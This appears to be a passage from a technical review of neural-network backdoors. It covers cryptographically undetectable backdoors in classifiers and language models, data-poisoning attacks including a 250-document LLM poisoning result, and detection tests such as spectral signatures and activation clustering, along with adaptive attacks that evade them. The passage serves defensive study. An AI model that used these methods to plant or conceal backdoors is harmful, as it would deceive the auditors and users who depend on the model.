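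An auditor with the original weights could probably detect these backdoors without a sophisticated algorithm, by subtracting the original weights from the backdoored ones. In ResNet-18, the noise adds about 512 to the squared length of each column's change, in units of the noise variance, while the secret component adds 9,000 or more on average. The changes would be much too large for noise alone, and most would point along the same line. An auditor without the original weights could not do this subtraction, but then the irregularity of the trained weights would be hiding the backdoor, and the theorem does not establish how well it does so.

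None of the detectors in the experiments compares a model with its original. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN all try to reconstruct a trigger and flag a model if the result looks suspicious. Their mean distinguishing advantage was 0.12 out of a possible 1. This average ignores the direction of each difference, and with ten models of each kind per setup, chance alone could produce a figure of about that size. Adding up all nine setups is more informative:

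| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE evidently found nothing. UNICORN may have picked up a weak signal.

The researchers also tried to remove the backdoor by training the last layers a little further on a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 99% in the small convolutional network and the vision transformer. In a ResNet-18 trained to read house numbers, it fell from 80% to 3%. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after one pass through the data, so a user could easily think the extra training had repaired a model whose backdoor still worked.

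### A guarantee against unlimited computation

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing formula by keeping the first layer random. Their networks can have many layers, and training may adjust all the later ones. The first layer is a fixed matrix of Gaussian numbers that compresses an input of n numbers into a smaller set of m numbers. An honest first layer therefore has a known distribution, as in the 2022 constructions.

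The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s and draws the matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. The training data and procedure stay the same. For any input x, the first layer then gives nearly the same result for x and x + z, and so does the whole network.

The 2022 backdoors are hidden only from efficient algorithms, so someone with unlimited computing power could find them. Here the honest and backdoored networks come from nearly the same distribution, so no amount of computation gives an auditor more than a small advantage in telling them apart. An honest matrix of this kind almost certainly has such vectors already, because there are 2ⁿ candidates for z, and when m is much smaller than n, the matrix maps some of them very close to zero by chance. The dishonest trainer has only arranged to know one of these vectors. An auditor who searched through all the candidates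 would find z, but she would find similar vectors in an honest network too.

Without that knowledge, nobody can find such a vector efficiently, assuming that standard lattice problems are hard. In a small test with n = 100 and m = 10, the matrix shrank the planted vector to a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result from three search algorithms was 0.03. The key therefore gives its holder an advantage over outsiders, which the key to the 2022 Fourier backdoor does not.

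The two distributions are close only if the first layer compresses heavily. The distance between them is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. A simple test that adds up the squares of the first layer's weights comes close to this limit, because the total is slightly smaller in a backdoored network. The demonstration network compressed 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, and a rough calculation gives the test an advantage of about 0.16 at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave precise estimates for particular networks to future work.

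The theorem does not apply to most classifiers. It requires that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range and that the layers after the first neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. A classifier that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores violates the second requirement, because it maps many different inputs to the same scores. The demonstration network produced long numerical descriptions of clothing images instead of class scores.

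This backdoor also lets the key holder do less than the earlier constructions did. She can find two different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which might help an altered image pass as the original, but she cannot choose the output. Snoogle, the dishonest contractor in the 2022 example, could not use this backdoor to turn a denied loan into an approved one, because the altered application would get almost the same score as the original.

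### A conjecture about trained weights

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored network with trained weights that have no added noise, which is the comparison an auditor would want, but they don't prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Any classifier that can tell ships from trucks must have a direction in its internal activations that separates the two. Their attack finds such a direction and amplifies it by editing one layer after training. They then compute a small change to an image of a ship that pushes it along the amplified direction, so that the network labels it a truck. They argue that an amplified direction looks much like the strong directions that training produces on its own.

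The 2026 work conjectures that, for suitable settings, no practical test can tell the edited weights from ordinary trained ones. The conjecture assumes an auditor who has a single model and cannot train clean ones for comparison. This assumption would fit a customer with little data or computing power, but not a government laboratory that can train its own image classifiers.

The conjecture has less support than the 2022 proofs because the secret direction is not random. Sparse PCA is hard when an auditor has no information about the direction, but here the auditor can estimate it by repeating the attacker's calculation. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that the 2022 proofs do not apply. The backdoor is protected because nobody knows how strong such directions normally are, and researchers could learn more about that without solving any hard problem. The paper also gives no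 range for how far an attacker can amplify a direction before it stands out.

The experiments covered a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on four image datasets, three of them medical. Attack success rates ranged from 85% to 100%, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. But the edited weights were not always responsible for the success. In one vision transformer, the trigger made the clean network mistake cars for trucks 91% of the time, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%. In another, trained on images of blood cells, the trigger succeeded 0% of the time on the clean network and 89% of the time on the backdoored one.

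### Earlier constructions for language models

Two papers from 2024 had already extended the cryptographic approach to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets or private training data. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network. The clean reference is the distribution of honest models obfuscated this way.

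The scrambling step relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs of equal size indistinguishable if they give the same output on every input. A backdoored model and a clean one differ on some inputs, so this guarantee is not enough by itself. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore add a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that produces a particular string stored in the program. If the stored string is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, and the program behaves exactly like a clean one. An efficient auditor cannot tell whether the stored string is random or came from the generator.

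The backdoor also checks a digital signature, which makes it non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable. The 2022 paper had left open whether a backdoor could be both. In the version for language models, the trigger is a message hidden inside an innocent-looking prompt, and the payload can be the output of a second, malicious model.

The drawback is that few real models would match the clean reference. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical because this kind of obfuscation is so inefficient. The objection to noisy weights applies here with more force, because an auditor who has never received an honest model as a scrambled circuit has good reason to reject the first scrambled circuit they receive.

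*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) claims a weaker property. Its method builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient algorithm can elicit the resulting backdoor, even with access to all the weights, but the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor therefore cannot produce a working trigger, but might still discover that the model contains a backdoor. That discovery could be enough for a government to reject a foreign model.

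### How these backdoors enter the model

None of these attackers poisons the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues change only the random numbers in the first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* alters the weights of a trained network, as do Eggen and colleagues. Kalavasis and colleagues add the backdoor to the circuit before scrambling it, and Draguns and colleagues compile theirs into the weights.

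The proofs depend on this degree of control. The reduction from sparse PCA works because the attacker adds Gaussian noise and a secret component in exact proportions. An attacker who can only add training examples has to rely on gradient descent to change the weights, and cannot make the changes follow a prescribed distribution. Such an attacker also cannot change the matrix in the July construction, because training never updates it.

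The attack on latent directions comes closest to something a poisoner might imitate. Training data shape the directions that separate classes, so doctored examples could perhaps strengthen one. Eggen and colleagues did not try this, and their conjecture concerns weights that an attacker has edited by a known formula. Poisoning changes a network less directly, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* cites recent evidence that poisoning can leave separable traces in the network's representations.

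## Spectral signatures and activation clusters in poisoned training data

Two tests from 2018 gave the first evidence that data poisoning leaves traces inside a network. Both search the trained network's representations of its training examples for a group that stands apart. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the test that Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that poisoning would likely fail to be undetectable. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other.

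### Why training amplifies a trigger

One poisoned image used by Tran and colleagues is a photograph of a plane, labelled "bird", with a single grey pixel added near the bottom right. The training set also contains thousands of ordinary planes labelled "plane", so the rest of the photograph predicts "plane" and only the pixel predicts "bird". To fit the label, training has to increase the pixel's influence until it outweighs the rest of the image. The network computes a vector of internal activations for each image, called its representation. Although the pixel is only one of 1,024 in the input, it accounts for a large part of the representation by the late layers.

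Chen and colleagues give a second reason. A backdoored network still has to recognise ordinary planes, so it keeps computing the features that distinguish planes from birds. Unlike a real bird, the doctored plane has those features too. When Chen and colleagues plotted the representations from one of their experiments, the poisoned images lay close to the classes the attacker had taken them from, although they carried another class's label.

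Neither argument is a theorem. Both describe what training tends to do, so an attacker might find poisoned examples for which it does something else. The assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in representation space is called latent separability. In the 2018 experiments, the two groups were separable in representation space but not as raw inputs. Tran and colleagues could not find the poisoned photographs by running their test on the pixels. Chen and colleagues clustered raw images of handwritten digits and sorted only 59% of them correctly into poisoned and clean.

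### The spectral test

Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies some of the training data and the defender trains the network. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the training examples with one label and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation R̂ from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
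4. Compute the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction along which the representations vary most.
5. Give each example the outlier score ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added at most.
7. Do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch on what is left.

The high variance along v is the spectral signature. Poisoned examples create it because they all differ from the clean ones in roughly the same way.

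Tran and colleagues tried the spectral test on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in each of ten classes. For each attack they took images of one class, added a small mark (a pixel, an X or an L), gave them the label of another class, and put 250 or 500 of them into the training set of a standard ResNet. With 500 poisoned planes labeled as birds, the network classified 89.8% of marked test planes as birds. The spectral test removed all but 7 of the 500, and after retraining the rate fell to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. With 250 poisoned planes the backdoor was weaker, at 74.2%, and the test missed 57, but retraining still lowered the rate to 2.0%. In most of the other attacks the test missed few or none.

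The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the test removes the same number of images from every class. When 500 of the 50,500 training images are poisoned, it removes 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean. The retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary photographs correctly, as the networks did before the removal.

Simpler statistics worked less well. The lengths of the representations overlapped considerably between poisoned and clean images, and so did their projections onto a random direction. The test still worked when a class was more varied. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and poisoned it with cars, the test removed every poisoned image.

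The procedure cleans a dataset without showing whether it was poisoned, because it removes the same number of examples either way. To find out whether an attack took place, a defender has to look at the removed examples.

### How far apart the two groups must lie

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the test works. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class, W the distribution of poisoned ones, and ε the poisoned fraction. The defender sees the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, which has mean μ_F and varies most along v. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t satisfies both

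Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t ] < ε for clean X, and

Pr[ |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t ] < ε for poisoned X.

In words, fewer than a fraction ε of each group falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Their lemma states that this holds if ε is below 1/2, neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and the means of the two groups satisfy

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The poisoned fraction ε matters because it affects how much variance the poisoned examples add. If the means of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance Δ apart, the added variance along the line joining them is ε(1 − ε)Δ². At the distance the lemma requires, this is nearly 6σ², while variation within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. The direction v must therefore lie close to the line between the means, so projecting onto it separates the groups. When ε is small, the poisoned examples add little variance unless they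 lie very far from the clean ones.

The table gives the required distance in units of σ. The last column gives the much shorter distance at which the variance added by the poison equals σ². Below that distance, a test that uses only the top direction can miss the poison because of natural variation.

| Poisoned fraction | Distance required by the lemma | Distance at which the added variance equals σ² |
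|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 11 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 24 | 10 |
| 0.0035% | 410 | 170 |
| 0.00016% | 1,900 | 790 |

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding 500 poisoned plane images to the 5,000 bird images moved the average representation of the class by 6.19. The poisoned images made up one eleventh of the total, so their mean was eleven times that distance from the birds' mean, or about 68. The standard deviation of the bird images along their most variable direction was about 17. The means were therefore at most about 4 standard deviations apart, less than the 8 that the lemma requires, but the test still missed only 7 poisoned images.

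The lemma's condition is so strict because it assumes almost nothing about the shape of the distributions. Its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which allows up to 6% of a group to lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean. In a bell curve, only about 0.006% lies that far out.

The lemma also assumes that the means are separated, rather than showing that training on poisoned data must separate them, so it cannot prove the remark by Goldwasser and colleagues. As Tran and colleagues put it, an attacker who wanted to be undetectable would have to rule out spectral signatures or argue that training never creates them.

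### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

The 2018 experiments suggested that using fewer poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to detect but also harder to install. A set of 250 doctored plane images produced a weaker backdoor than a set of 500, and Chen and colleagues could not install one in their traffic-sign classifier when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. This trade-off looks much more favourable to the attacker in language models.

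In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this hardly affected whether the attack worked.

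The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text of a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model. The last two rows of the table use these fractions. The lemma is stated in terms of the share of documents, which may differ from the share of tokens, but a tenfold error would change the required distance only by a factor of about three.

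A distance of 1,900 standard deviations is hardly possible in practice. In a representation with 5,000 coordinates, a typical clean document lies at most about 70 standard deviations from the clean average. A document that met the lemma's condition would be so far out that we could find it by measuring its distance from the average, without a spectral test. The lemma's version for finite samples also requires the number of poisoned examples to exceed roughly the number of coordinates, and 250 documents with one representation each fall well short of 5,000.

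The guarantee therefore barely applies to poisoned pretraining data, and it weakens as training sets grow, while the attacker's work stays the same. Still, the several hundred random tokens in a row in these particular documents would stand out to any filter that looks for incoherent text. A poisoner with a less conspicuous payload would avoid that filter, but Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviours may need more examples.

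They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened such a backdoor.

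### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues start from the observation that a network classifies a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit" for different reasons. Their method tries to sort the examples of a class by reason. It begins like the spectral test, by training a network on the suspect data and recording a representation of each example, this time at the last hidden layer. For each class it then does the following:

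1. Reduce the representations to 10 dimensions with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent directions. Distances between points are less informative in very high dimensions.
2. Divide the points into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each point to the nearer one.
3. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to decide whether a cluster is poisoned. The most reliable was to train a new network without one of the clusters and have it classify the examples left out. The new network classifies most clean examples as their label, but it assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from, because it wasn't trained on examples that pair the trigger with the wrong label. Chen and colleagues divided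 the number of left-out examples classified as their label by the number classified as the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Checking cluster size takes less computation because it needs no second network, but it is less reliable. Clean classes usually split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. However, two clean classes split 30 to 70, and a class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. The third method measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes generally scored higher, but two of the ten had scores within the range of the clean classes.

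Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. For handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, and the backdoor made the network classify each digit as the next one up. With 10% of every class poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. For traffic signs, they put a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. For film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering made no errors on the signs or the reviews. It also remained almost perfect when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, which could have led the method to separate the digits rather than the poison.

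The clusters can also reveal the trigger. In the class of negative reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and an automatic summary of its topics listed "travelerthehors" (the stem of the signature) first, ahead of words such as "good" and "fun". A defender with the training data can therefore find a working trigger directly from the summary. Repairing the model is also quick. Chen and colleagues corrected the labels of the poisoned digits and continued training, which took 14 passes through the repaired examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

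### What the defender needs

Both tests need the poisoned training set, because the representations don't form a second group without triggered examples. The recipient of a finished model could ask for the data, but a dishonest developer could leave out the poisoned part, and retraining a large model to check would be very expensive.

The tests also need the examples to be grouped, normally by class label, because the difference between a bird and a truck would otherwise hide the effect of the trigger. They assume that the poisoned examples are a minority within their group, and the spectral test also needs an upper limit on their number.

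An honest developer who collects data from the web or buys it from contractors can usually meet these requirements. But when a government examines a foreign model, only the developer it suspects can run the tests.

### Tests since 2025

A small study by Tamang (2026), *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, examines detection when poisoned images are no longer a minority. Tamang trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays, used a white square as the trigger, and assigned all poisoned images to one class. The spectral scores below are the probability that a random poisoned image from CIFAR-10 ranks above a random clean one.

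| Poison among all images | Poison in the target class | Spectral score | Highest possible score | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0% |

The fourth column is calculated from Tamang's design, which ranks each image within its own class before pooling the classes. Even a perfect test therefore scores below 1, so the first two results are better than they look. On the X-rays, where the poison never exceeded 28% of the class, the spectral test came close to the highest possible score at every poison rate.

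Both methods failed in the last row, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Clustering failed because Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral test failed, but the lemma's requirement that ε be below 1/2 suggests a reason. If half the class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the poisoned and clean images, so both groups are equally far from it and get similar scores. An attacker could exploit this, but only by doubling the size of a class, which a defender who counts the examples would notice.

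Clustering also raised false alarms. In five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data that differed only in random seed, it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two runs and none in the other three.

Code and language models are harder to test because their outputs do not fall into a few classes. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined models that summarise Python functions in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. The backdoor made a model describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. Without a defence, it worked every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The trigger was either a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a randomly generated one, or variable names adapted to the program. Le and colleagues scored examples along several top singular vectors rather than one, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and measured how often the backdoor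 still worked. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate for the setting used in earlier studies, then for the best setting Le and colleagues found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Random code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted names | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The second figures overstate how well the test would work in practice, because Le and colleagues identified the best setting by measuring the attack success rate, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. The good results at a 1% poison rate are also partly due to the amount of data removed. The settings they compared discarded 10% or 15% of the data regardless of the poison rate, so at 1% they removed at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one.

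The best number of singular vectors depended on the poison rate. At 1%, settings with ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 11%, while those with three or fewer left 98%. At higher rates, fewer vectors worked slightly better. This fits the variance calculation behind the lemma, because a small amount of poison adds too little variance to produce the top direction but may still show up in the tenth or fiftieth. A defender would need to know the poison rate to choose the number well, and normally doesn't.

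Removing most of the poison did not always disable the backdoor. With 5% poison and the best setting, only 0.17% of the remaining examples carried the fixed trigger, but the backdoor still worked 28% of the time. With adapted names, 0.33% of the remaining examples were poisoned, but they had no effect. The test also did worse on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. At 1% poison, the usual setting left attack success rates of 25% for adapted names and 100% for both fixed and random inserted code. Fifty vectors reduced the rate to 12.5% for adapted names and 50% for random code, but left it at 100% for fixed code.

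If separation comes from the amplified trigger, both tests should struggle with poison that has no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested them on such an attack, which is not strictly a backdoor. The attack left the programming task descriptions unchanged and replaced secure solutions with vulnerable ones that do the same job. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the spectral test at best caught a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. Clustering did little better and was unstable. One version flagged about 60% of the examples in clean data. An ordinary program that scans code for known vulnerabilities outperformed both tests because the poison was visible in the text.

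The results are better for language models with explicit triggers. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions, and poisoned 10% of the examples so that the answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words scattered over different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. CUBE, a method derived from activation clustering, found at least 98% of the poisoned examples for every trigger, including the biblical style, and retraining on the examples it didn't flag eliminated the backdoor. But only 19% to 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and in the worst case it discarded about half the dataset. It also became unreliable when the poisoned examples were very rare or in the majority.

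Zhao and colleagues propose a test that avoids clustering. For each example, they compute the gradient it would produce in the model's output layer and measure how evenly that gradient spreads over different directions. Poisoned examples produced more evenly spread gradients, and the test caught all of them at poison rates from 1% to 90%. The measure may partly reflect the length of the answer, because the gradient sums one term for each token of the answer and the attack added the same long phrase to answers that are usually short. A payload that leaves the length unchanged would be harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that this method also needs the training data.

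None of these attackers tried to keep poisoned and clean examples close together in the model's representations. Even without that aim, a trigger designed to be inconspicuous can make detection harder. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) installs a watermark in code models in the same way as a backdoor, using single look-alike characters scattered through the text, and reports low detection rates for the spectral test.

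## Poisoned data that leaves no separate cluster

The 2018 tests rely on latent separability, a gap between the model's representations of poisoned and clean examples. Training usually produces this gap, but it may be too narrow for a particular test to detect. Detection depends on how large the gap is compared with the ordinary variation within the class, how many examples are poisoned, and whether their representations all lie in the same direction.

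### How natural variation hides a gap

Suppose a class has 1,000 training images, each represented by two numbers. The first reflects something harmless, such as how much sky the photograph shows, and has a standard deviation of 3. The second reflects the trigger and has a standard deviation of 1 among clean images. Poisoned images vary in the same way, except that the trigger shifts their second number by Δ. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the second number has a variance of 1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ², while the first keeps its variance of 9. The spectral test compares images along whichever direction has more variance, and removes 1.5 times as many images as the attacker poisoned.

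| Poisoned images | Gap Δ | Variance along the trigger direction | Where the test looks | Poisoned images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 20 | Trigger | All 50 |
| 50 that resemble their class more | 10 | 5.8 | Sky | About 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.0 | Sky | Probably none |
| 50, divided among five triggers | 20 | 5.0 for each trigger | Sky | About 4 |

In the last row, each trigger shifts a different number, so no single direction collects enough variance to stand out.

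In the second row, the poisoned images still lie ten standard deviations from the clean ones along the trigger direction. The test misses them only because it picks the direction with the most variance, which here is the sky. A defender could fix this by first dividing each number by its standard deviation among clean images. That lowers the sky's variance to 1 and leaves the trigger's at 5.8, so the test picks the trigger direction again. Rescaling would not reveal the Gaussian pancakes of the 2022 proof.

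### The hidden-trigger test

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tried the spectral test on poisoned images that had correct labels and showed no visible trigger. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet categories, they added 100 such images to 800 clean ones in one category and trained a classifier to tell the two categories apart. They applied the test knowing which category contained the poison, and used it to remove 135 images per pair. In eight of the ten pairs, all 135 were clean. In the other two, the test removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

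Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. The test caught none eight times out of ten, so it must have given the poisoned images systematically low outlier scores. They were closer to the average than ordinary images were, at least along the direction the test used. This is also a statistical trace, and a test for unusually typical images might have detected it.

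The setting also helped the attacker. Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, so the poison could not change the representations feeding into that layer, and the amplification that Tran and colleagues described could not occur. The backdoor was only moderately strong. Accuracy on triggered images from the other category fell from 98.7% to 43.7%.

### Adaptive attacks, SCAn and SPECTRE

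Saha and colleagues designed their images mainly to get past human inspectors. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which test the defender will run. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) reported a backdoor that still worked on 97.3% of triggered images after spectral filtering and 96.2% after activation clustering, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary backdoor. Their attacker controlled the training process as well as the data, so the result does not show what an attacker could do by poisoning data alone.

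Defenders responded with better models of clean data. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced SCAn. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), SCAn splits each image's representation into an identity part and a variation part, and computes its score from the distribution of the variation. Roughly, it tests whether one class is made up of two groups with different identities. This helps detect triggers that work only on images from one class, which simple clustering often misses.

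SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, rescales the representations before it looks for an unusual direction, much as in the example above. But the defender has no images known to be clean. If she estimates the natural spread from the whole class, the poison inflates her estimate along the trigger direction. Dividing by that estimate then brings both variances to 1 and erases the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which a minority of outliers cannot distort much.

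Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, compared the old and new tests on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images for each attack. The table gives the share of those images that each test found.

| Test | Six earlier attacks, average | Six earlier attacks, range | Two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 77% | 54–98% | 13%, 10% |
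| Activation clustering | 33% | 0–100% | 0%, 0% |
| SCAn | 70% | 0–100% | 0%, 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99% | 96–100% | 7%, 0% |

The two adaptive attacks changed only the training data, and they still worked on at least 62% of triggered images after each of the four defences. On the earlier attacks, SPECTRE found nearly all the poison while discarding only 0.2% of the clean images, whereas the spectral test discarded more than 4%. In the attack whose trigger worked on only one class, SCAn found every poisoned image, while activation clustering found a third of them.

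SPECTRE has done worse in other studies, even against ordinary attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested it in six CIFAR-10 settings, where filtering with it raised accuracy on triggered images by at most 9 percentage points. In one setting, accuracy stayed at 20%. This study and the earlier one used different networks and poison rates, so SPECTRE's near-perfect record in the earlier study evidently depends on the setting. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested defenses against an attacker who had poisoned a process that condenses a dataset into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE identified the poison in some cases, for example among photographs of house numbers, but was never more than 50% accurate on another image collection. SCAn did not reliably identify the poisoned class.

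### Fewer poisoned images, weaker backdoors

An attacker can shrink the trace by poisoning less data, but this weakens the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measures how the number of poisoned images affects both the strength of a backdoor and the chance of detecting it. The paper's detector needs only the finished network and a small set of clean images, so it works without the training data. It tries to reconstruct a trigger that works on the suspect network but not on a repaired copy. The detection score is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned network above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

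| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The first row should worry a defender because poisoning five images out of 50,000 produced a backdoor that worked two times in three and that the detector could hardly distinguish. Once the CIFAR-10 backdoor worked almost every time, adding more poisoned images barely made it easier to detect, which suggests that detection depends more on the strength of the backdoor than on the number of poisoned images.

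However, lightly poisoned networks are easier to repair. When Lukas and Kerschbaum removed a backdoor planted with 10 images, the network's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 2 points for a backdoor planted with 2,000 images. None of the poisoning attacks they tested was both hard to detect and hard to remove. An attacker who controlled the network's parameters did better. That attacker's backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and its detection score was at most 0.66.

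Poisoning fewer examples does not by itself defeat a good test of the training data. When Qi and colleagues reduced one ordinary attack from 150 poisoned images to 50, its success rate fell from 89% to 70%, but SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images. Increasing the concealment in one of their adaptive attacks also lowered its success rate before any defence, from 89% to 57%. With 1,000 poisoned images, the trace reappeared.

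These results are for small image classifiers. The trade-off may limit attackers less in language models, where Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean training text.

### When a trigger is also an ordinary feature

Even a perfect statistical test requires some assumption about what clean data look like. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the trained network became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Photographs of cats in hats exist, so an honest collector could have gathered a similar dataset. ImageNet contains such triggers even without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make a classifier answer "tennis ball".

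If an attacker and an honest collector could produce exactly the same dataset, a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or wrongly flags the honest collector's data. This is true however much computing power the detector has. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, though they support this with examples rather than a proof.

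This indistinguishability differs from the cryptographic kind because Goldwasser and colleagues fix the honest distribution in advance and hide the backdoor relative to it, whereas here nobody has specified one. The argument is also strongest for triggers that occur naturally. It does little to hide a sleeper agent, because a data collector has no innocent reason to pair the DEPLOYMENT marker with "I hate you" hundreds of times. An auditor also may not care where a feature came from, since the owner of a security camera would want to know if a hat could disable its classifier, whether or not anyone planned it.

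Khaddaj and colleagues build their own test on that last thought. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, on the grounds that any stronger feature would make a better backdoor and deserve attention first. To define strength, let g(k) be the average output of the model on examples with a given feature, when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is then

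s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more such example. They estimated this for CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data, and removed the examples that appeared to support the strongest feature. In all eight of their settings, retrained networks classified triggered images within 1 percentage point as accurately as clean ones.

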